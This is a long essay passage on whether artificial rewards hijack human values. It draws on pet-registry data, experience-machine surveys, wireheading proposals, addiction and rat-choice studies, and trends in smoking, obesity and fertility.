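If pets were parasites in the full sense, we would expect their owners to have fewer children because of them. The Star's *Trading cries for barks* (2026) reports a joke in Taipei that a stroller in the biggest park is more likely to hold a pet than a baby. Registered pets in Taiwan have outnumbered children under 15 since 2020, according to TaiwanPlus' *Booming Market for Animals as Taiwanese Choose Pets Over Children*, which includes interviews with owners who say they chose pets instead of children.

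The owners' reasons, however, include money, the pressure on families where both parents work, and the strain a child could put on a couple. All of these would still apply if they had no dog, so the dog may have followed the decision rather than caused it. *Pet Attachment and Its Impact on Family Planning in Singapore* describes owners buying birthday cakes for their "furkids" while the country's birth rate was at a record low. The two trends may also have a common cause, such as later marriage.

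Gillet and Kubinyi's review *Redefining Parenting and Family* (2025) connects the rise of child-like dogs with shrinking families. A follow-up, *Q&A about the child-like role of dogs in western societies* (2025), says that dogs are filling a gap left by the loss of big families and close communities, rather than simply replacing children. Kubinyi (2025) notes that probably few owners regard their dog as a substitute for a child, and that families with children are more likely to own dogs, perhaps because they have bigger homes. Kubinyi also mentions that pets could reduce births less directly, because someone who puts a lot of time and emotion into a pet may have less left for finding a partner, and lacking a partner is the leading reason people don't have children.

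### Evidence from Taiwan's pet registry

The best data come from Taiwan, where owners have had to register dogs since 1999. *Cats, Dogs, and Babies* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) linked the pet registry to tax records covering 23 million people. Among dog owners, 67% had a child, compared with 66% of people of the same age and sex who had no dog. Among cat owners, the figure was 45%, compared with 48% of similar people without a cat. These gaps are small, and they don't show whether having a pet changed people's likelihood of having a child.

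The researchers then looked at what happened after various events.

| Event | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Someone gets a dog | They are about 33% more likely to have a baby than people who get a dog later |
| Someone has a baby | They become much less likely to get a new dog |
| Someone's child or spouse dies, or they divorce | They become more likely to get a dog |
| A county introduces or raises its bonus for new babies | New dog ownership rises by about 21% in the first year |

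Chen and colleagues suggest that couples use a dog to practise for having a child. Births rose after people without children got a dog, but not after existing parents did, which supports this idea. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive because people choose when to get a dog. A couple might move in together, get a dog, marry and then have a baby without the dog causing the marriage or the birth. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues report that marriage rates were already rising before the dog arrived, as we would expect if these couples were settling down anyway.

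The baby bonus is a better test, since individual couples don't decide when their county will offer one. Economists call pets and children *substitutes* if making children cheaper leads people to get fewer pets, and *complements* if it leads them to get more. In the first year after a bonus, the share of people getting a new dog rose from about 0.33% to 0.40%, which suggests that pets and children are complements. The effect faded within a few years.

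Chen and colleagues express the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in dogs for each 1% change in the cost of a child:

elasticity = 21.2% / −16.1% ≈ −1.32

It is hard to accept that the cost of a child fell by 16.1%. That figure matches a bonus of NT$30,000 (roughly US$1,000) divided by one year's spending on a child, about NT$186,000 under the researchers' assumptions. Over 18 years, the same bonus would cover less than 1% of the cost, and the elasticity would be about −24. It would be very strange for such a small saving to make people want dogs so much more, especially since people who have a baby then get fewer dogs. The direction of the effect may be right, but something else about these counties could have contributed to it.

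The registry also covers only about 71% of dogs and 58% of cats, and it doesn't reliably record when a pet dies. Even so, its data show no sign that owning a dog generally prevents births. Dog ownership rises after a death or divorce, which suggests that pets are more likely to replace lost company than to substitute for babies.

A better test would compare people who couldn't have a pet with similar people who could. If a city stopped landlords from banning pets, for example, researchers could see whether its tenants later had fewer children than tenants elsewhere.

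### Spending and culture

Taiwanese dog owners spend an average of NT$30,093 a year on their dogs, about 3% of a pet-owning household's total spending. Chen and colleagues estimate that a child takes about 20%. A dog therefore costs roughly a sixth as much as a child, and is unlikely to make a child unaffordable. Stoeckel and colleagues put American spending on pets at over $50 billion a year in 2014, spread across about two-thirds of the country's households.

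The place of pets in the family varies a lot between cultures. According to Gillet and Kubinyi, the rise in pet ownership is most pronounced in urbanised Western and East Asian societies. Elsewhere, many people keep dogs mainly to guard or herd, even though those dogs have faces that could also prompt care. Owners within one society also differ. Hogrefe's *From pets to family members* points out that a dog is a child substitute for some people and a friend or playmate for others, and that its role can change over a lifetime, so some people end up looking after a dog and children at once.

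The psychologist Harold Herzog's account makes this variation easier to explain. According to National Geographic, he thinks that people have an inborn readiness to form attachments and that culture determines which animals they get attached to. If an infant-like face were enough by itself to create attachment, people everywhere would treat dogs as close companions.

### Robot pets

A robot pet can trigger the drive to care without any animal that needs care. The best-known example is PARO, a Japanese robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to touch and voices. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. A second group got the same seal as a plain soft toy, with its robotic features switched off, and a third had their usual care.

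In video recordings, residents with the working PARO robot talked to it and looked at it more than other residents did with the soft toy. They also showed somewhat more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care, but PARO had no clear advantage over the toy on either measure. The three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. The robot's movements and noises evidently attracted attention, but any comfort may have come mostly from having something soft to hold.

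In a smaller trial in 2008, Marian Banks and colleagues gave some of 38 nursing-home residents visits from a real dog and others visits from Sony's robot dog, AIBO. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had no visits, and the trial found no difference between the two dogs. With so few people, it could easily have missed one. Weekly visits also differ from living with a pet, and they bring human company as well.

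These results suggest that some of what people get from a pet doesn't depend on the animal having a mind, but they don't show that owners would trade their dogs for robots. An owner who found out that their dog had been a robot would probably feel cheated, even if it had comforted them well.

### A hijacked value or a wider one?

Devoted dog owners plan their days around walks, hurry over when the dog whimpers and rent a worse flat because it allows dogs. On reflection, many think they are right to care about the animal for its own sake. On the four-degree scale, a dog's influence can therefore extend to a person's endorsed values, which is further than the evidence shows for social media. Either pets are one of the most successful cases of hijacking, or a technology or animal can change what people value without hijacking them.

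Ignorance doesn't explain owners' approval. Newspapers have covered Archer's theory since 1997, and Taiwanese pet registrations have grown fairly steadily since the early 2000s. But as with Frankfurt's willing addict, approval alone can't settle whether pets hijack the drive to care for infants.

Whether caring for a pet counts as a misfire of the drive to care for infants depends on how we describe the drive. A drive to care for one's own offspring misfires when someone feeds a dog, but a drive to care for small, dependent creatures succeeds, because the dog really is hungry. Natural selection favoured the drive because it helped people's own offspring, but people who love their dogs usually give a reason more like the dog's dependence on them. A value belongs to the person who holds it, so that person's own description seems the better guide to whether it has gone wrong. By that standard,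 loving a dog widens the value, while worrying about whether a robot seal is lonely would be a mistake about what the seal can feel.

Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs flatter, rounder and more infant-like faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe as a result. Someone who buys one for its face, and then loves it, has let the features that trigger care outweigh the welfare of the animal they care about. That choice is much closer to hijacking than the love is. If the owner learns about the breathing problems and chooses a longer-nosed dog next time, the face distorted only their choice of dog and left their values intact.

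Archer's concern about human relatives also still applies, because people who care for pets as well as humans have to divide the same time and money more widely. Friends can seem demanding compared with a pet that never criticises. An owner who gradually stops seeing people may endorse each evening at home and still regret the isolation that results.

Pets make it easier to test whether a change of values was a hijacking. The test requires a long time away from whatever caused the change, and most owners eventually have that time because they outlive their pets. Many then get another dog, which could look like relapse, so researchers would have to ask people what they care about before they get their first dog and again a few years after it dies.

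## Surveys on whether people would choose artificial pleasure

Reliable, lifelong artificial pleasure isn't available yet, so philosophers ask people to imagine being offered it. The best-known version is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Tomasik adapted in the example of the parent with two children. For decades, most philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse. Since about 2010, researchers have surveyed students, online workers and philosophers, and found that between 5% and 87% favour some form of artificial pleasure, depending on the details.

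### What Nozick wanted to prove

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which people float with electrodes attached to their brains. They experience writing a great novel or making a friend, and believe it is really happening. Every two years they wake briefly to choose more experiences from a library. Everyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice to plug in is for life.

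Nozick is arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only suffering is bad. If hedonism is right, nobody has a self-interested reason to refuse a machine that gives them more pleasure. He thinks we have three such reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

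Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" could make people brave or kind before they plugged in, and a "result machine" could produce whatever results they would have achieved in the world. Nozick thinks we would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

The 1989 text adds an example without a machine. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, and never learns that critics laugh at him behind his back, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would wish this life on a child, even if it felt happy.

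Even if everyone refused the machine, it wouldn't follow directly that hedonism is false. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people care about reality for its own sake because it really is good for them. In New Statesman (2025), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp sums up the argument's reputation by saying that Nozick apparently showed "that hedonism is rubbish". But the inference fails if people refuse the machine for some other reason.

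### Would people leave the machine?

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 study of 72 American undergraduates. In his scenario, a stranger tells you that you have been in an experience machine all your life by mistake. You can return to reality, or stay and forget the conversation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions of the scenario, each given to 24 students.

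| What students learned about their real life | Share who chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard argues that people refuse Nozick's machine mainly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, since using the machine would mean leaving the life they know. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also points to risk aversion and to online worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

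Half the students chose to stay in De Brigard's machine rather than leave it for life as a millionaire in Monaco. People who care only about reality should choose Monaco, and so should people who care only about pleasure, assuming that a millionaire's life is pleasant. Bias may explain why so many stayed, but they may also have been thinking of the people they would leave behind. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine means giving up every existing relationship. Staying for the sake of friends isn't obviously irrational, even though the friends in this scenario are part of the program.

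Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard's story still involves status quo bias, but in favour of the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove this bias entirely. Students read about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on his family and friends, 55% of the students chose the machine, compared with 16% of the 79 students who read Nozick's own story.

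Weijers also tested versions in between. Rewording the story to cut irrelevant worries raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of the reader added about 12, and giving the stranger a past in the machine added another 12. The change aimed most directly at the status quo, the last one, accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

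Rowland reused the Boris scenario but made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 online participants, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland concludes that many people may hold a mixed view, in which reality is good in itself but enough pleasure can outweigh it. De Brigard's prison result fits this view well.

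The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants in Rowland's study couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This matters less because only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Its stronger objection is that when both lives are equally happy, choosing reality means giving up no happiness, so someone who sees even a 5% chance that reality matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

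### What people object to losing

Other researchers changed what the person would have to give up. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine to a pill that makes experiences pleasant and a pill that improves general functioning. In Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), 140 American online workers read a story in which they were offered a private machine with imitations of the people they knew. Another 101 read the same story, except that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not participants accepted.

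In 2021, Kelly Inglis surveyed people at a Chinese university about a machine that would give every sentient being a constant, heroin-like high but no simulated world.

| What the researchers offered | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| A machine that gives almost only pleasant experiences | 29% |
| A pill that makes experiences pleasant | 53% |
| A pill that improves functioning | 89% |
| A private machine, with family and friends left behind | 42% |
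| The same machine, after family and friends have entered their own | 68% |
| Constant pleasure for everyone, with no simulated world | 5% |

Nearly twice as many people accept the pleasure pill as accept the machine. The pill changes their feelings but leaves them with their real friends and jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two offers aren't comparable, because the pill doesn't cut people off from reality and only stops their feelings from suiting the situation. That difference makes the comparison useful, because it suggests that many people who refuse the machine would accept feelings that don't match the facts, as long as their lives stayed real. Part of the gap is probably also due to familiarity, since most people have taken a pill but nobody has lived in such a machine.

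Both groups in Weijers's study considered the same machine, so familiarity can't explain the difference in their answers. The share refusing fell from 58% to 32% when people would lose their families either way, so nearly half of the refusals seem to depend on keeping those relationships. This partly supports the neuroscientist's suggestion that people refuse because they vividly imagine their family's grief. Still, about a third preferred a reality without anyone they loved to a more enjoyable life with imitations.

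The popularity of the functioning pill suggests that people welcome help with achieving things, though it also asks them to give up very little.

Inglis's machine is the closest of these to wireheading in the strict sense, and hardly anyone favored it. However, Inglis asked whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, which invites a moral judgment about humanity. Respondents may also have pictured it as boring or squalid despite the description. A fairer comparison would ask people whether they wanted the same high for themselves.

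### How far to trust the answers

In Weijers's test of Nozick's story, 34% of the students who refused to plug in gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Even if all of them had agreed to plug in, about 55% of all the students would still have refused. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, but some of these people had only called the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons.

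Training in philosophy doesn't seem to do much to help people take the story as written. Löhr's *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2018) tested several versions of it on philosophers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39% of other people. For example, one philosopher worried that a girlfriend would be sad.

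Smith raised the deeper problem that someone filling in a questionnaire doesn't feel what they would in front of a real machine. The Encyclopedia replies that detachment makes people more rational. That may help in working out what is good for people, but not in predicting what they will do.

If Byrnes is right that people are only weakly drawn to pleasures they haven't tried, the surveys will understate the machine's appeal. Weijers's 2018 story describes readers as having tried the machine and enjoyed it, but they have only read about it. Nozick had no objection to short visits, and a company selling such a machine would surely offer a free trial. Although the surveys are decent evidence about who would sign up for life before trying the machine, they are poor evidence about who would still refuse after a week inside.

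The first customers might also be unusual. In Weijers's 2018 study, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed that week were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, so these links may be due to chance. But people with less to lose might understandably be more willing. Nozick deliberately set aside whether the machine is better than a terrible life.

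### Wishing a platform had never existed

People can judge social media after years of using it. In a 2024 Harris Poll, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two prominent critics of social media, asked 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Half said yes for X and 47% for TikTok, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in Willison (2025). Fortune reported 43% for Snapchat, 37% for Facebook and 34% for Instagram, compared with 21% for the smartphone, 17% for streaming services such as Netflix and 15% for YouTube.

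MediaPost reports that 60% of these people spent at least four hours a day on social media and that nearly all had tried to limit their use at some point.

Heavy use doesn't by itself lead to regret. *The State of Social* (Angus Reid Institute, 2026), a Canadian poll, found that 71% used Facebook every week but only 50% viewed it positively, while 61% used YouTube weekly and 80% viewed it positively. Artificiality doesn't explain the regret either. A Netflix drama resembles a small, temporary experience machine with fictional people in it, yet few young adults wish Netflix didn't exist. They are much more likely to regret the platforms that connect them with real people.

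People can also wish a product didn't exist without thinking it has harmed them. In the Harris Poll, 52% said social media had benefited their lives and 29% said it had hurt them. So at least 18% of respondents wished TikTok had never been invented without saying social media had hurt them. Some may have been thinking of its effects on other people or politics, and others may be in the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe.

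Someone who uses TikTok every day but wishes it had never existed may resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or may stay only because their friends do. In either case they use TikTok without approving of it, which is evidence that it hasn't hijacked the values they endorse. The poll is less informative about people with no regrets, because people whose values had been hijacked might also approve of TikTok.

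People can also express a wish without acting on it, and their actual choices are more mixed. The World Happiness Report (2026) describes people who were happier during a month without Facebook but would still want a significant payment to give it up for another month. This could be habit or the same trap. But they may also value something about Facebook other than how it makes them feel, such as knowing what their friends are doing. If so, they are giving up some happiness for something else they value, as people do when they refuse the experience machine.

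### The case for plugging in

If pleasure is the only good, a perfect wirehead has lost nothing. They have no friends and achieve nothing, but a hedonist values friends and achievements only as sources of pleasure, and the wirehead has a better source.

Hedonists still have to explain why so many people refuse. Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. Contact with reality has usually brought us pleasure, so we keep wanting it even when a machine would bring us more. This fits Byrnes's account of how desires form, but a desire shaped largely by reward need not be a mistake, as with a parent's love for a child.

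Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral concerns distort the comparison. A real novelist or scientist contributes to other people's lives, so we may judge the real life better overall and wrongly conclude that it is better for the person living it.

Hedonism gives much less support to the electrodes people have actually used. If Berridge and Kringelbach are right that most of these electrodes produced wanting with little liking, the patients got cravings but hardly any pleasure, which is the only thing hedonists value.

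In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) tries to design a better form of wireheading. He distinguishes "fast" euphoria (from stimulants or excitement), "slow" euphoria (from opioids or a hug) and "spiritual" euphoria (from meditation or psychedelics). Drugs don't bring lasting happiness because they cause tolerance and withdrawal. He thinks electrodes avoid both, but accepts that some people would use them compulsively. Another problem is that fast euphoria reinforces whatever the user is doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

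His solution is to re-engineer the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes another kind easier to reach. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, work with intense enthusiasm in the morning, explore strange creative states in the afternoon and relax blissfully at night. They never feel bad or want to stay in one state for long, so they keep learning, earning a living and seeing friends. He thinks they have to stay productive, or they would lose out to competitors who don't care whether anyone is happy.

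In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, this would give each pleasure its own brake without requiring hunger or pain. Nobody knows how to build it. Gómez-Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research, probably including genetic engineering. He is much more confident that electrodes provide undiminished bliss than the evidence from patients justifies.

Link and Leona also escape most of Nozick's objections, since their friends and their work are real. They are more like people who have taken the pleasure pill, which about half of Hindriks and Douven's participants would accept. But their feelings don't respond to events. If Link died, Leona would presumably still have a blissful evening. Nozick ends his 1989 text by wishing for a life to which happiness is a fitting response, a wish that Leona couldn't satisfy.

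### What a perfect wirehead would have lost

*Desire theories* of well-being hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want actually happens, whatever they believe has happened. A parent in the machine may see a healthy, laughing child, but if the real child is ill, the parent's desire for the child to be well is unfulfilled. This explains why the machine would be bad for most people, but it also implies that the machine would be good for the minority who want to enter, which many people find hard to accept. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

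Wireheading creates a further difficulty because it can change what people want. Suppose a woman wants to raise her child, keep her friends and play the piano, and an electrode replaces all three desires with a desire for more current. Her life now satisfies her new desire completely but none of her old ones. A desire theorist could count only the desires she would keep after learning what caused them, but a completely captured person might still approve of the electrode, which is also a problem for the test for hijacked values.

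*Objective-list theories* avoid this problem by holding that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Nozick takes this view of contact with reality, and says that we desire it because it is important, not the other way round. On these theories, the woman with the electrode is worse off without her friends, however content she is.

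It is hard to decide what belongs on the list and to justify it to someone who is perfectly happy without it. Surveys can't settle this, because answers change so much with the wording and a majority can be wrong about what is good for everyone. Pleasure can also be on the list, as in Rowland's mixed view, so the students who would rather stay in De Brigard's machine than wake up in prison may be choosing well, even though they would be giving up something that matters.

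## Population records of addiction, birth rates and lasting values

People's answers to questions about imaginary machines change with the wording, but whole populations already live with rewards their ancestors never had. Millions of people have tried cocaine, almost anyone in a rich country can afford to eat too much sugar, and contraception lets couples have sex without having children. Health agencies and statisticians have tracked the results for decades, though their records show what people do more reliably than why they do it.

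### How many users become dependent

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses a national survey to estimate how likely it is that Americans who try a drug will ever become dependent on it. Dependence here means having at least three of seven symptoms, such as withdrawal or repeated failure to cut down, in the same year. The table also includes the study's figures for ten years after first use, which Drug Policy Facts quotes, and recovery times that the same team published separately.

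| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Ever dependent | Years until half of dependent users recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 6 |

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent. Nicotine is the exception, though few people would say a cigarette gives more intense pleasure than cocaine. This fits the idea that wanting a drug can grow without much liking for it. But shops sell cigarettes everywhere and a smoker may light twenty a day, so rates of dependence also reflect how people buy and use each drug.

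Newer figures look worse. *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018) estimates from an Australian survey that 34% of cannabis users and 47% of opioid users develop a use disorder. According to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026), 61.6 million people in the United States used marijuana in 2025, and 19.3 million of them, or 31%, had a marijuana use disorder.

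These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 8.9% in the table. A use disorder includes milder cases than dependence does, and the American 31% leaves out everyone who tried marijuana and stopped. Rates also differ by age. Among people who had first used cannabis more than three years earlier, about 20% of adolescents had a disorder, compared with 11% of young adults, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Development of Substance Use Disorders By Adolescents Estimated Using NSDUH Data*.

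Dependence also ends more often than people commonly think. *Addiction and Choice* uses the American survey to show that a roughly constant share of people still dependent recover each year. For cocaine, half recover in five years, or about 13% a year. If every dose added to a drug's value, as in Redish's model, we would expect quitting to get harder with longer use and the yearly share to fall. However, household surveys miss people who have died or are in prison, so they probably make recovery look easier than it is.

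### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

In 1971 two US congressmen returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10–15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, proposed that the army test soldiers' urine before they flew home and make anyone who tested positive stay for two weeks of detoxification. Jaffe also asked Lee Robins, who had studied heroin use among young men in American cities, to find out what became of the soldiers.

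In *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, Hall and Weier (2016) go back to the original reports because people with opposing views of addiction have quoted them selectively. Robins's team selected 450 returning enlisted men at random and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and checked the men's answers against urine tests and army records. The table covers the random sample and the later follow-up of some of these men.

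| | Share of veterans |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had withdrawal symptoms there for at least two days | about 20% |
| Used heroin at all in the first 8–12 months at home | 10% |
| Became addicted again in those months | just under 1% |
| Were addicted at some point in the first three years at home | 5% |

At most about one in twenty of the soldiers addicted in Vietnam relapsed in their first year home. At the time, more than 90% of treated heroin addicts in the United States relapsed within a year, and many people refused to believe Robins's findings.

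Part of the contrast comes from who ends up in treatment. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. Clinics mostly see people who can't stop on their own, so a doctor could treat addicts for a whole career without seeing a typical case.

The soldiers also had a milder habit than most American addicts. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost about $6 a day, so men could smoke it, and only 9% of the users injected. Most used it less than once a day and for under a year. In the United States, a $20 street bag was 10% pure, which made injecting the efficient way to use it.

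Still, most veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. They stayed away from it mainly because they feared addiction, illness or arrest, or because their friends and family strongly disapproved. About one soldier in five had come to crave the drug, but their other concerns seem to have survived and to have guided their choices again once they were home.

Some men may have replaced heroin with alcohol. About a quarter of the men had been heavy drinkers before the war. In Vietnam, where the army restricted alcohol, this fell to a sixth. Three years after their return, more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin.

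Going home changed the price, the company and the surroundings at once. Experiments with rats suggest that surroundings alone can matter, and that the direction of their effect can depend on the drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews work in which rats worked harder for heroin in their home cage than in a separate test cage, but harder for cocaine in the test cage.

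### What rats choose when they have a choice

Laboratory rats that can press a lever for cocaine usually have little else to do. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats an alternative. Each day the rats tried two levers and then chose between them eight times. One lever gave an injection of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the saccharin.

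The researchers tried hard to reverse the result. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still chose saccharin. Delaying the sweet water by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference a little. Thirst didn't explain the preference, because rats chose cocaine over plain water. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and more than tripled their intake. Given the choice, they also switched to saccharin within days.

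Simple versions of incentive sensitisation do not easily explain this result. The rats ran around more after repeated doses of cocaine, a standard sign of sensitisation, yet they chose a sugar substitute over the drug. A sensitised animal may want the drug more than it used to and still want something else more.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* pools many such experiments, in which 16 of 184 rats (8.7%) preferred cocaine. The share stayed below 15% even among rats with the heaviest past use. Humans show roughly the same pattern, with a vulnerable minority among many who can take or leave the drug.

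However, the saccharin that these rats chose over cocaine is also an artificial reward. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that intense sweetness is itself addictive. A more modest interpretation is that rats don't value cocaine much when they have a better alternative. The experiment can't settle this, because a choice between two rewards shows only which one the rats prefer.

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. The rats chose company over heroin and methamphetamine, as NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) explains. This held for both sexes, for different doses, and for rats that had scored high on a test for addiction. Company was less effective at keeping rats from choosing the drug when it was delayed.

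### When the drug wins

Alcohol gave the opposite result in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022). Of 32 male Wistar rats, 28 preferred alcohol to a short time with a cagemate. Other rats, which had lived alone for at least two weeks, pressed for company more than twice as often as rats that lived in groups, but when they had to choose, they took alcohol about 96% of the time. The researchers then increased the number of presses needed for alcohol. The isolated rats stopped preferring alcohol only when it took 28 presses and company took 2, at which point they had no preference.

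The same laboratory had found that only about 15% of Wistar rats chose alcohol over saccharin, so these experiments do not show that alcohol is more powerful than heroin. They differ in the strain of rat, the drug and the kind of meeting offered. In this experiment, a meeting lasted well under a minute, and the group-housed rats had company for the rest of the day.

Breeding also affects how much of a drug rats take. In studies listed in *Fischer 344 and Lewis Rat Strains as a Model of Genetic Vulnerability*, Lewis rats generally take more morphine, heroin and alcohol than Fischer 344 rats, though the results for cocaine are mixed. Those studies measured only intake, so we don't know how the two strains would choose if they had an alternative to the drug.

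The soldiers in Vietnam were bored and homesick, and they had access to pure heroin but little alcohol. At home they had their families back and could buy alcohol. The rat experiments make it plausible that these alternatives were a large part of why soldiers stopped using heroin, but the experiments can't reproduce the fear of being arrested or of disappointing one's mother.

### Smoking and the growth of defences

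The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It fell even though nicotine has the highest dependence rate in the table, which should make tobacco the hardest of these products for a society to give up. Health warnings gave people a reason to stop, taxes made cigarettes more expensive, and indoor smoking bans removed many of the cues to smoke.

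Smoking took two generations to decline because smokers find it so hard to quit. According to the CDC, 68% of American smokers wanted to quit in 2022 and 53% tried, but only 9% succeeded. Most smokers therefore resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. They voted for restrictions, or at least put up with them, partly because they had never approved of their habit.

SAMHSA reports that cigarette smoking fell between 2021 and 2025, while vaping rose between 2022 and 2025, driven by people over 25. Overall use of nicotine products didn't clearly change. Someone who switches from cigarettes to vaping will probably live longer, but may want nicotine as much as before.

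A newer defence acts directly on appetite. Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, make people feel full sooner. In a 2021 trial by John Wilding and colleagues, adults on one of these drugs, semaglutide, lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. Louis Aronne and colleagues (2025) found that people lost about 20% of their weight on tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, compared with 14% on semaglutide.

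In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the drugs strengthen the brake on appetite that very tasty food overrides. The effect isn't permanent. A year after stopping the drugs, people in Wilding's trial had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

Semaglutide may also reduce the desire to drink alcohol, though the evidence for this is far weaker than for its effect on appetite. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug drank less in a laboratory session, had weaker cravings and drank less on the days they drank, but they drank on no fewer days. An earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, in 127 patients found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days.

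People who take these drugs pay to weaken their desire to eat, which is about as direct as evidence of a second-order desire can be. Their choice suggests that years of overeating had not convinced them that overeating was worthwhile.

### The toll of opioids and obesity

These defences have come too late for many people. Alcohol kills about 2.6 million people a year worldwide, and other drugs, excluding tobacco, kill about 600,000, according to *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*. Of the 296 million people who used those other drugs in 2021, 39.5 million had a drug use disorder. In the United States, overdoses killed about 105,000 people in 2023, most of them involving opioids. About 40% of American adults have obesity, compared with about 30% around 2000.

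In *Predictive regulation and human design* (2018), the neuroscientist Peter Sterling traces obesity and addiction to sudden abundance. He argues that the brain evolved to match scarce resources to needs and to make people content with small satisfactions. For the past 250 years, many people have had far more than they need, yet they keep wanting more. This is a persuasive account of obesity, but it explains less about why most people with the same supermarkets and the same access to drugs don't become addicted.

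Deaths are also a poor measure of how many people are addicted to a drug. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, can kill in tiny amounts, so overdose deaths can soar without more people craving opioids. In 2024, American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter, to roughly 80,000. Changes in the drug supply and the availability of treatment are much more likely to explain such a large fall in one year than a change in people's desire for drugs.

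Obesity can likewise spread without anyone coming to value food more. A person who eats slightly too much every day for twenty years may never feel a craving as strong as a smoker's.

### Fewer children than people want

Natural selection favoured many human drives because they led to surviving children, yet people now satisfy these drives while having few children. In 2024 the birth rate was 0.75 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.6 in the United States, below the roughly 2.1 that a population needs to replace itself without immigration. If having descendants were our deepest value, contraception would count as a highly successful hijacking of human drives.

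But as Alex Turner points out, evolution didn't produce people who try to spread their genes as widely as possible. It makes more sense to ask whether people have the children they want.

Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) studied women born in the early 1970s in 19 European countries and the United States. In every country, these women had fewer children on average than their generation had intended in its early twenties, and more of them stayed childless than had planned to.

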